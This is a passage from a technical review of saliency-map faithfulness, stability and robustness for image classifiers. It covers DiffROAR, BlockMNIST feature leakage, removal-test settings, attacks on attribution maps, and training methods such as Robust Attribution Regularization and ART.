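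These gains came with a loss of accuracy outside ImageNet that grew with the budget ε. For a larger version of the encoder, average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.0% to 70.1% with ε = 1/255 and to 61.0% with ε = 4/255. On satellite photographs, it fell from 62.7% to 31.6% even at the smallest budget. On ImageNet, the source of the fine-tuning images, accuracy rose by one percentage point at that budget.

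With the new encoder, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, produced slightly sparser attention maps. The map's peak fell on the right object for 11 of the 144 test images (7.6%), up from 8 (5.6%).

In a small user study, 20 people saw a photograph with four Grad-CAM maps for different classes, without the class names, and guessed which map belonged to the correct class. When the model's prediction was correct, they guessed right 73% of the time with the original CLIP and 74% with the fine-tuned one. When the prediction was wrong, their success rate rose from 40% to 65% with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model produced an appealing map for the true class even though it had predicted another one, and participants often chose the sparsest map. Sparsity helped them find the right answer but drew their attention away from the class the model had chosen.

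## Whether the sparser maps are more faithful

Researchers can compute a saliency map's sparsity from the map alone. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network trained on photographs relies on. The evidence on robust classifiers comes mostly from removal tests and from artificial data in which researchers planted the signal. Some studies also asked experts whether the maps highlight the right places, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

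### DiffROAR

A gradient saliency map is a useful guide to a prediction only if pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests this assumption with DiffROAR, which extends the ROAR test to the lowest-ranked pixels.

1. Train a standard or robust classifier and rank the pixels of every image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's score.
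2. Make two altered copies of the dataset. In one, keep the highest-ranked k% of pixels in each image and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep only the lowest-ranked k%.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the lowest-ranked pixels from the accuracy for the highest-ranked ones.

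If the new networks reach 60% accuracy from the top tenth of the pixels and 35% from the bottom tenth, the DiffROAR score is +25 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with small gradients predict the class better than those with large ones.

Standard classifiers did badly on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes), residual networks scored below zero when k was less than about 40%. On Fashion-MNIST, a fully connected network did no better than a random ranking. Standard training gave positive scores throughout only on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Robust classifiers scored above zero on all four datasets, and larger attack budgets during training raised their scores. Shah and colleagues tried three other architectures on CIFAR-10, keeping 20% of the pixels. The scores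 were about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 6/255.

Sparsity does not seem to be the reason for the improvement. Networks trained against l2 attackers also scored much higher than standard ones, although Lunk and colleagues found that l2 training hardly changed the sparsity of maps on CIFAR-10. DiffROAR uses only how the pixels rank, so shrinking the low scores does not affect the result unless it changes the ranking. Gong and colleagues even found that DiffROAR scores fell as a stronger l1 penalty made the maps sparser.

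Like ROAR, DiffROAR never runs the original network on the masked images, so Shah and colleagues must assume that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. If every pixel carries the same information, all rankings score zero, regardless of which pixels the original network uses.

The retrained networks may also learn from the shapes of the masks, which would favour robust classifiers because their top-ranked pixels tend to trace the object. Filling the masked pixels with random noise instead of zeros did not change the results on CIFAR-10, but noise can also leave the shape visible. Skipping the retraining did not solve the problem either. Standard residual networks still failed the test, but standard fully connected networks now passed it.

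### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

For a more conclusive test, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the informative pixels were. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square patch of lines that looks the same in both classes. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the null block to zero almost never changed a prediction. A map of what the network used should therefore leave the null block dark.

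The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, while the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the null block. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other attribution methods also highlighted the null block in standard networks but not in robust ones.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the signal appears in other images. To test this explanation, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The maps from standard networks trained on this version highlighted the digit and left the null block dark.

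A network that looks for digits in both places may respond to a few strokes added to the null block, and the leaked gradient correctly shows this sensitivity. But someone looking at the map would probably conclude that the square patch contributed to the prediction, which it did not.

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises and how adversarial training can prevent it. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and its sign is the class. The other nine numbers are zero. A network that adds up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five, including the four that are zero.

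An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.35 can lower all five numbers by 0.35, which changes this network's sum from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the class. A network can resist the attack by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35 and counting only the amount by which a value falls outside that range. Under the strongest attack, the signal falls to 0.65 and still contributes 0.3, while the other numbers contribute nothing. The resistant network's gradient is 1 for the signal and 0 for the other numbers.

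Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same contrast. The standard network gave equal weight to all five positions, while the network trained with a budget of 0.35 highlighted the one that held the signal. Shah and colleagues also analyzed standard training of infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If training converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin, and they proved that at least one such classifier has equally large gradients wherever the signal can appear and zero gradients elsewhere. They leave open how adversarial training prevents leakage in ordinary photographs.

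### Three training regimes compared

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sparsity, stability and faithfulness on the same networks. They compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter in an intermediate layer produces. The smoothing step comes after the network's first block of layers. It blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

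new maps = A + W(G(A))

Here A is the original feature maps, G is the blur and W is the mixing. Abrupt changes between neighbouring values can make the gradient change abruptly, and the blur is meant to dampen them.

For input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to an image without changing the prediction and compared the saliency maps before and after. Their measure of similarity, SSIM, compares the visual structure of two pictures. For output-side stability, they compared the change in the map with the change in the logits, the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Their measure is called relative output stability (ROS), but a higher value means a less stable map:

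ROS = largest value of (relative change in the attribution) / (change in the logits)

The search for the largest value covers nearby inputs with the same prediction, and a small minimum in the denominator prevents division by zero.

To measure faithfulness, they used ROAD, which tests the effect of removing pixels without retraining the network. It replaces the top-ranked pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus some noise, so the image looks less artificial than one with blacked-out pixels. The score is the average drop in the network's output as more pixels are replaced, so higher is better. The table gives results for the plain gradient, except for the last column, which gives ROAD scores for Integrated Gradients. All values except accuracy are averages over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

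| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | ROS | ROAD, gradient | ROAD, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
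| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

For the plain gradient, adversarial training clearly raised the ROAD score only on CIFAR-10, from 0.20 to 0.23. On Fashion-MNIST, where sparsity rose the most, the score fell slightly. Smoothing raised the score on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19, although it barely changed the sparsity. Integrated Gradients improved on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but not on Fashion-MNIST. Across these networks, the Gini index predicts the ROAD score poorly.

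Even the increases are hard to interpret, because each score comes from a different network. If one network's output falls more than another's no matter which pixels are removed, its ROAD score will be higher even if its map is no better. Subtracting the drop caused by removing random pixels would correct for this, but the score does not include that step.

The stability results also depend on the measure. Under input noise, maps from adversarially trained networks were steadier than maps from standard ones on all three datasets, and smoothing made them steadier still. But adversarial training worsened output-side stability on all three. Smoothing reversed about 65% of this loss on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on ImageNette, but only 5% on CIFAR-10. With the Gaussian filter, ROS for the plain gradient remained above the standard network's value on every dataset. A mean or median filter brought it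 below that value on ImageNette, to 2.52 and 2.55 respectively.

Some of the deterioration may be an artefact of ROS. Its numerator divides the change in each pixel's score by the original score, so tiny changes in near-zero scores can raise ROS a lot, and sparse maps have many near-zero scores. Its denominator is the change in the logits. Adversarial training tends to make this change smaller, which raises ROS even if the map changes as much as before.

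Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students did not know which network had produced each map. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
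|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the map from ordinary adversarial training, and 15% chose the standard one. Some students described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharper but incomplete.

The students could judge whether a map looked reasonable, but not whether it matched the network's calculations. They reported more trust in the classifications of adversarially trained networks, which made about twice as many errors as the standard networks on these datasets.

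### Expert judgement and known signals

Medical images allow a stricter check of plausibility, because specialists know where the signs of disease are. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) applied the method to the diagnosis of skin cancer. The robust networks' maps were sharper and mostly highlighted the lesion. Within the lesion, they picked out areas where the colour varied strongly, a common sign of melanoma. In the same study, fine-tuning a robust network with a small learning rate made the maps sharper still. Highlighting these areas is a more specific match to the signs of disease than outlining the lesion, but it does not establish that the network's diagnosis depended on the colour variation.

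In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) had six radiologists rate saliency maps for chest X-rays, knee MRI and CT scans of the lungs. The researchers used a variant of adversarial training with two sets of batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Original and attacked images have different statistics, so each kind got its own normalisation layers but shared the other weights.

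For 100 images of each type, the radiologists scored how well the map guided them to the disease, from 0 (useless) to 5 (clear and unambiguous).

| Images | Standard | Adversarial, single normalisation | Adversarial, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The radiologists found the standard maps almost useless. Dual normalisation gave the best maps for every image type, and its advantage over single normalisation was largest on the knee scans. Its mean ratings were still only around the middle of the scale.

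These ratings measure clinical usefulness, which can conflict with faithfulness. Han and colleagues describe networks that estimate a disease's severity from a hospital department's tag on the X-ray. As with the husky and the snow, a faithful map would highlight the tag, but it should be rated 0 for clinical usefulness.

In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) replaced expert opinion with a numerical target. Functional MRI (fMRI) records activity across the brain, and decoding predicts from that recording which task a person was doing. The researchers first created artificial "brain" images of 32 by 32 pixels in three classes, A, B and C. Some active regions belonged to one class, some to two, and some to all three.

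The target map for a class is its pattern of activity minus the average pattern of the three classes. For class A, the values are as follows.

| Where the region is active | Value in class A | Average over classes | Target score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A and B, or A and C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All three classes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only, or C only | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B and C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

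A good saliency map for A should correlate with these scores. It should ignore activity common to all classes, however bright, and give negative scores to regions that indicate another class. A second criterion is that, for an image of class A, the gradient of class B's probability should match the difference between the two patterns, which is the change that would turn one into the other.

Every model classified the artificial test images perfectly, but their maps varied widely in quality. When the active regions were always in the same place, a simple classifier that compares each image with the class averages gave the best maps by the first criterion. When the regions moved slightly from person to person, an adversarially trained linear network did best by that criterion, slightly ahead of an adversarially trained nonlinear one. The nonlinear network did best by the second criterion in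 both cases.

McClure and colleagues then used real brain scans of people performing seven tasks, taken from the large Human Connectome Project collection. The true patterns were unknown, so they approximated each one by subtracting a person's average activity across tasks from that person's activity in one task. A convolutional network trained against an l2 attacker gave the best maps by both criteria. Its accuracy was 98.07% and the standard network's was 98.39%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

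The target describes which activity distinguishes the tasks, but a network does not have to use all of it. In the artificial data, a network could identify A from the region that is active only in A and ignore the regions that A shares with B or C. A perfectly faithful map of that network would not match the target. This mismatch is less of a problem in BlockMNIST, because the null block contains nothing that could help a network classify the image.

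### How removal tests depend on their settings

Removal tests avoid this problem by observing the network itself, but their results depend on how the experimenter removes the pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined this dependence in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch draws on the others. The researchers removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster and the explanation is better.

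They compared three ways of filling the removed patches with a fixed value, as well as attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's attention computation without changing its pixels. The table shows results for a random patch order and three attribution methods: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention weights.

| Removal method | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
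|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the image | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM appears slightly worse than a random order when removed patches are replaced with black, but it is clearly better when they are hidden by attention masking. The best method beats random removal by only 0.009 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking. The black value lies outside the range of intensities in the scans, so confidence falls quickly whichever patches are removed. The order of the two best methods also depends on how patches are removed, although the differences between them are small.

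The ranking also depends on how much of the curve the score covers. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie over the full curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout is ahead when the score covers only the first 30% of removals. Most class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed substantially.

Poolpol and colleagues studied one classifier that was only 57% accurate, and did not compare standard with adversarially trained networks. Their results are still a reason for caution about the ROAD scores of Bhusal and colleagues, where the largest gain from adversarial training was 0.07 and all the scores used the same kind of filler. Repeating the comparison with several fillers and a random ordering for each network would show whether that gain is real.

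### The map explains a different classifier

Even a perfectly faithful map of a robust classifier describes that classifier, not the standard one someone may already be using. In the ImageNette experiment of Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, so the two networks must have given different answers on at least 25.5% of the test images. For those images, the robust network's map explains an answer that the standard network did not give.

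A loss of this size is avoidable. The training on ImageNette seems to have worked poorly, since the resulting network classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly even though the attack budget was just 1/255. Gong and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy on the same dataset with their mildest l1 penalty.

Han and colleagues argue that enough data and separate normalisation layers (dual normalisation) can eliminate the loss in performance from adversarial training. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Ordinary adversarial training lowered the AUC on the small MRI and CT datasets, and the gap was smaller with 191,027 chest X-rays. With dual normalisation, they found no significant difference from standard training on any of the three datasets. The dual network also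 closely matched the standard network on 22,433 X-rays from another institution.

However, dual normalisation complicates the explanation because it gives the network two modes. Han and colleagues compared the layers' activations and found that the mode for original images resembled a standard network, while the mode for attacked images resembled an ordinary adversarially trained one. A map can explain a diagnosis only if both come from the same mode.

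Two networks can also be equally accurate while using different features. The standard and robust fMRI networks performed almost identically, but their maps differed. If a hospital replaces the standard network with the robust one, the robust network's map explains the new diagnoses but not those the standard network has already made.

In *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021) tried to keep a standard classifier and use only the robust network's maps.

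1. Train a robust counterpart with the same architecture, using projected gradient descent with an l2 budget.
2. Compute the counterpart's saliency maps with SmoothGrad.
3. Train the standard classifier together with an explainer, a small network that turns the classifier's last convolutional feature maps into a saliency map.

The last step minimises

classification loss + 0.35 × ‖E(h) − g‖

where h stands for the classifier's feature maps, E(h) for the explainer's output and g for the robust counterpart's map. After training, the explainer produces a map in 9 milliseconds. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, takes 1,875 milliseconds.

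Zeng and colleagues evaluated the maps with ROAR. The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained without the top-ranked 80% of pixels. Lower accuracy is better. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Source of the ranking | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.2% | 38.3% |
| Gradient, standard network | 80.0% | 36.8% |
| SmoothGrad, standard network | 69.9% | 32.7% |
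| SmoothGrad, robust network | 63.7% | 26.5% |
| Occlusion, standard network | 57.7% | 24.1% |
| Explainer trained on standard maps | 81.5% | 37.9% |
| Explainer trained on robust maps | 54.9% | 19.8% |

The robust maps were clearly better targets for the explainer. With standard maps as targets, its ranking was little better than random. But occlusion on the standard network did better than the robust network's own maps at this level of removal, so good ROAR scores do not require adversarial training.

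Zeng and colleagues also claim that the robust network's map explains the standard network more faithfully than that network's own gradient does. ROAR cannot support this claim, because its score doesn't depend on which network the map is supposed to explain. Someone who outlined the objects by hand, without seeing any network, could also get a good score.

The explainer has a similar problem because it reads the standard classifier's features but is trained to copy the robust counterpart's map, even where the two networks rely on different pixels. Zeng and colleagues point out that the explainer's maps changed when they replaced the weights in the classifier's last block with random numbers. This shows that the maps depend on the classifier's features, but a network trained to outline objects from the same features would also pass the test.

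## Training classifiers whose attributions resist attack

Ordinary adversarial training protects a classifier's predictions, and steadier saliency maps are at most a by-product. Since 2019, researchers have also trained classifiers to resist attacks on the saliency map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced these attacks, which change an image too little for a person to notice and leave the predicted class the same, but substantially alter the saliency map. For example, a pathologist could receive the same diagnosis for two scans that look identical, with different tissue highlighted in each.

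### The attack and its scores

For an attribution A and a classifier f, the attacker solves

maximise over δ: D( A(x), A(x + δ) )

under two constraints: no pixel changes by more than ε, and f predicts the same class for x + δ as for x. D measures how much the two attributions differ. A classifier has attributional robustness if even the worst such δ leaves its attribution almost unchanged. Random noise seldom finds the worst δ, so the stability under noise that Bhusal and colleagues measured is a weaker property.

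Two scores for the damage are common, and both depend only on how the pixels rank. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored pixels that stay in the top k after the attack. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pixel pairs that keep their order minus the number that flip, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a reversed one. If an attack swaps the top two of four pixels, five of the six pairs keep their order, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The top-2 overlap is still 100%, but the top-1 overlap is zero.

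The top-k overlap expected by chance also varies with image size. Two unrelated rankings of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit share about 13% of their top 100. For a 128-by-128-pixel image with k set to 1,000, the overlap is about 6%.

### Why curvature makes attributions fragile

A gradient map changes when the slope of the network's output changes, and curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Near x,

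∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, is the most that the gradient can change per unit of perturbation.

A tiny network with a sharp bend illustrates the problem. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. Its output is 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. A change of 0.01 in each input therefore moves all the importance from one feature to the other. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) has the same problem, since its scores change from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51).

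Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version, makes the gradient change less. A parameter β sets how sharply softplus bends. With a β of 10, the gradient in the example moves only from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525).

For a network with a single unit, f(x) = σ(w·x + b), a short calculation gives a bound on the change. The gradient is σ′(w·x + b)w. A perturbation δ changes w·x by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, using l2 norms throughout. If M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative σ″, then σ′ changes by at most M‖w‖‖δ‖. Multiplying by the length of w gives

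‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ M ‖w‖² ‖δ‖

The sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has M = 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. The table gives the bound for a perturbation of length 0.1.

| Weight norm | Bound on the change | Longest possible gradient | Bound as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 19% |

Halving the weights divides the bound by four, but it also halves the gradient, so the bound relative to the gradient falls by half. The bound is nearly tight. At the worst inputs, the gradient changes by about 0.92 with the original weights and 0.24 with the halved weights.

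With only one unit, however, the gradient is always a multiple of w, so an attacker can make the map fainter or stronger but cannot reorder the pixels. Reordering requires several units with different weights, as in the example with two inputs, where the perturbation switches one unit off. For a weighted sum of units with output weights aⱼ, the same argument gives a bound of M(Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖²)‖δ‖.

The largest second derivative of softplus is β/4, which grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues proved in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) that the gradient of a deep softplus network changes between two inputs by at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, times the distance between the inputs measured along the surface of the function. Training can therefore make attributions more robust by reducing the curvature,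 either directly or through a penalty on unstable maps. None of the training methods below comes with a certificate, which is a proven limit on how much the map for a given image can change.

### Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, put the attack inside the training objective:

minimise over θ: E[ L(x) + λ · max over x′ of s( IG(x, x′) ) ]

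Here x′ is any image within the budget ε of x, and IG(x, x′) is the Integrated Gradients of the loss L, with the original image x as the baseline and x′ as the input. Each entry is one pixel's contribution to the change in loss from x to x′. The function s turns these entries into one number.

If s is the plain sum and λ is 1, the objective is the same as in ordinary adversarial training. The entries add up to L(x′) − L(x) by completeness, so the objective becomes the average of the largest L(x′). Adversarial training therefore controls attributions, but only weakly, because contributions can cancel. If one pixel contributes +5 and another contributes −5, the sum is zero even though the attribution has changed a lot.

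The l1 norm adds up absolute values, so this cancellation cannot occur. Chen and colleagues call the resulting method IG-NORM. A variant, IG-SUM-NORM, penalises both the sum and the l1 norm, so the attacker maximises L(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁, where β is a weight unrelated to the β in softplus.

For linear classifiers with an l-infinity attacker and a convex loss, IG-NORM with λ = 1 also reduces to adversarial training, an equivalence that Chalasani and colleagues proved too. The strongest attack makes every contribution positive or zero, so none cancel. The two objectives differ only in networks with hidden layers. Approximating Integrated Gradients with a single gradient at x turns the penalty into one on the size of the input gradient.

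The penalty differs somewhat from the quantity that the attack maximises. The penalty uses IG(x, x′), while an evaluation compares two maps computed from a black baseline. When all the paths are straight lines, the difference between those maps need not equal IG(x, x′). For example, suppose the function is x₁x₂, with x = (1, 0) and x′ = (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the attribution changes from (0, 0) to (½, ½), but IG(x, x′) is (0, 1).

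Training alternates between an attack and a weight update, as in adversarial training. Integrated Gradients is itself computed from gradients, so both steps need second derivatives. The table shows top-k overlap and Kendall's correlation for correctly classified test images after an attack on Integrated Gradients. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs. The value of k is 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets.

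| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6% / 0.18 | 62.6% / 0.24 | 71.4% / 0.28 | 72.5% / 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% / 0.46 | 46.1% / 0.63 | 59.2% / 0.62 | 72.1% / 0.67 |
| GTSRB | 54.2% / 0.68 | 68.9% / 0.75 | 74.8% / 0.76 | 74.0% / 0.77 |
| Flower | 8.1% / 0.50 | 55.9% / 0.78 | 64.7% / 0.76 | 66.3% / 0.80 |

On Flower, the standard network's overlap after the attack is close to chance. Ordinary adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement there, while the new penalty accounts for most of it on Fashion-MNIST. IG-SUM-NORM beats adversarial training on both scores for every dataset, but IG-NORM has a slightly lower rank correlation than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower.

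IG-SUM-NORM reduced accuracy on untouched images by between 0.8 and 5.4 percentage points compared with standard training. IG-NORM protected predictions less well than adversarial training did on all four datasets. On Flower, the IG-NORM model classified 24% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained model.

The optimisation worked poorly. At the end of training on MNIST, the ordinary loss was around 1, but the attribution penalty was still between 10 and 20. Training deeper networks was unstable, which Chen and colleagues connect to the second derivatives.

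### Aligning the gradient with the image

ART, short for attributional robustness training, does not compute Integrated Gradients during training. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, started from the observation that a robust classifier's gradient tends to resemble the picture. If g(x) is the gradient of the correct class's score, the triangle inequality gives

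max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε

with both maxima over the perturbations within the budget. If the gradient always stays close to the image, it cannot change much when the image hardly changes.

ART encourages this resemblance with a loss based on cosine distance, d(g, x) = 1 − g·x/(‖g‖‖x‖), which ignores the scale of the gradient:

L_attr = log( 1 + exp( d(g, x) − d(g*, x) ) )

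where g* is the gradient for the wrong class with the highest score. The loss is low when the correct class's gradient resembles the image more than g* does. For each training image, the method works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Take three steps of projected gradient descent to make L_attr as large as possible.
3. Update the weights to lower the classification loss plus half of L_attr on the resulting image.

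The gradients in L_attr use softplus with β = 50, because the second derivative of ReLU is zero almost everywhere.

The bound does not explain why the gradient should resemble the image in particular. The same inequality holds, without the ε, if any fixed picture replaces x + δ on the right, so a gradient that always resembled the same unrelated picture would be just as stable. Choosing the image makes the map more plausible because it looks like the object. But Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, point out that bright pixels outside the object, or an object darker than its surroundings, pull the attribution away from the object.

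ART made attributions on CIFAR-10 more stable than adversarial training did, with a top-k overlap of 92.9% compared with 69.0%. It also made other attributions more stable. For the plain gradient, the overlap was 76% with ART and 14% with a standard network. Singh and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, which pushes an image's map towards the map of a different image. The overlap with the original map was 71% for ART and 32% for adversarial training.

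They then used the maps to draw boxes around birds, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together. With the plain gradient, a ResNet-50 got 50% right after standard training, 67% after adversarial training and 83% after ART. With class activation maps, which come from a late layer, standard training did best at 60%, and ART reached 59%. Like the fine-tuning of CLIP, ART mainly made the gradient easier to read.

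### Shaping the maps of the right and wrong classes

Sarkar and colleagues noticed that attributions were more fragile when the true class's attribution map spread over the whole image and when pixels scored highly for a wrong class. To address both problems, one of their two training penalties turns each map into a probability distribution over pixels and measures how far that distribution is from uniform. Training pushes the strongest wrong class's map towards uniform and the true class's map away from it.

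The other penalty compares each pixel's score A in the original image with its change ΔA under a perturbation. The penalty is |ΔA| if the change runs against the sign of the score, but only |A·ΔA| if it reinforces the score. For a pixel that scores 0.5, a fall of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty and a rise of 0.1 adds 0.05. The rule barely penalizes a rise in a pixel that scores near zero, even though the rise could lift an irrelevant pixel into the top k. If the pixel scores 0.02, for example, a rise of 0.1 adds 0.002.

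During training, the attacker maximises the same quantity as in IG-SUM-NORM, with a weight of 1. On the small networks that Chen and colleagues used, the top-k overlap rose from 72% to 81% on MNIST, 72% to 82% on Fashion-MNIST, 74% to 77% on GTSRB and 66% to 70% on Flower. On the three datasets where the penalties were tested separately, each achieved between about half and three quarters of the gain. Training took up to 25% longer than with Robust Attribution Regularization.

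The comparison with ART uses wide residual networks, which are much larger. The table again shows top-k overlap and Kendall's correlation.

| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | ART | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% / 0.49 | 69.0% / 0.72 | 92.9% / 0.92 | no result |
| SVHN | 60.4% / 0.57 | 39.7% / 0.56 | 61.4% / 0.73 | no result |
| GTSRB | 68.7% / 0.76 | 86.1% / 0.88 | 92.0% / 0.89 | 92.1% / 0.95 |
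| Flower | 38.2% / 0.56 | 80.8% / 0.84 | 79.8% / 0.85 | 95.5% / 0.98 |

The choice of network matters as much as the training objective. On Flower, ordinary adversarial training of the large network gave an overlap of 80.8%, compared with 66.3% for IG-SUM-NORM on the small one. Singh and colleagues list the small-network figures next to their own, which makes ART's advantage over Robust Attribution Regularization look larger than the evidence supports. Sarkar and colleagues compare methods on the same architecture, but they describe their scores as medians, while the earlier papers report averages.

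Adversarial training does not reliably protect attributions. On SVHN, it lowered the overlap from 60% to 40%. Stable attributions also do not guarantee stable predictions. When the attack targeted the prediction, the ART network classified only 33% of Flower images correctly, compared with 70% after adversarial training and 74% with the method of Sarkar and colleagues. The attribution scores exclude these failures because they cover only perturbations that keep the predicted class.

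Sarkar and colleagues also compared the new maps with those of a standard network on the same images. On Flower, the rank correlation was 0.72 for adversarial training, 0.80 for Robust Attribution Regularization and 0.90 for their method. Their network therefore seems to rank the pixels much as the standard one does, but the two may still use them differently. When ten people chose the map truest to the object, 70% preferred the new method's maps on Flower and 40% on MNIST.

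### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which scales each weight update, also affects curvature. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that raising the learning rate can make gradient maps about as stable as an explicit penalty does, with almost no extra computation.

A large learning rate keeps gradient descent from settling in minima where the loss has high curvature in the weights. If the loss has curvature c along some direction in weight space, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands farther away. The steps converge only if the curvature is below 2/η, which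 is 20 here, so a larger learning rate rules out more minima. The effect is strongest near the edge of stability, the highest learning rate at which training still works.

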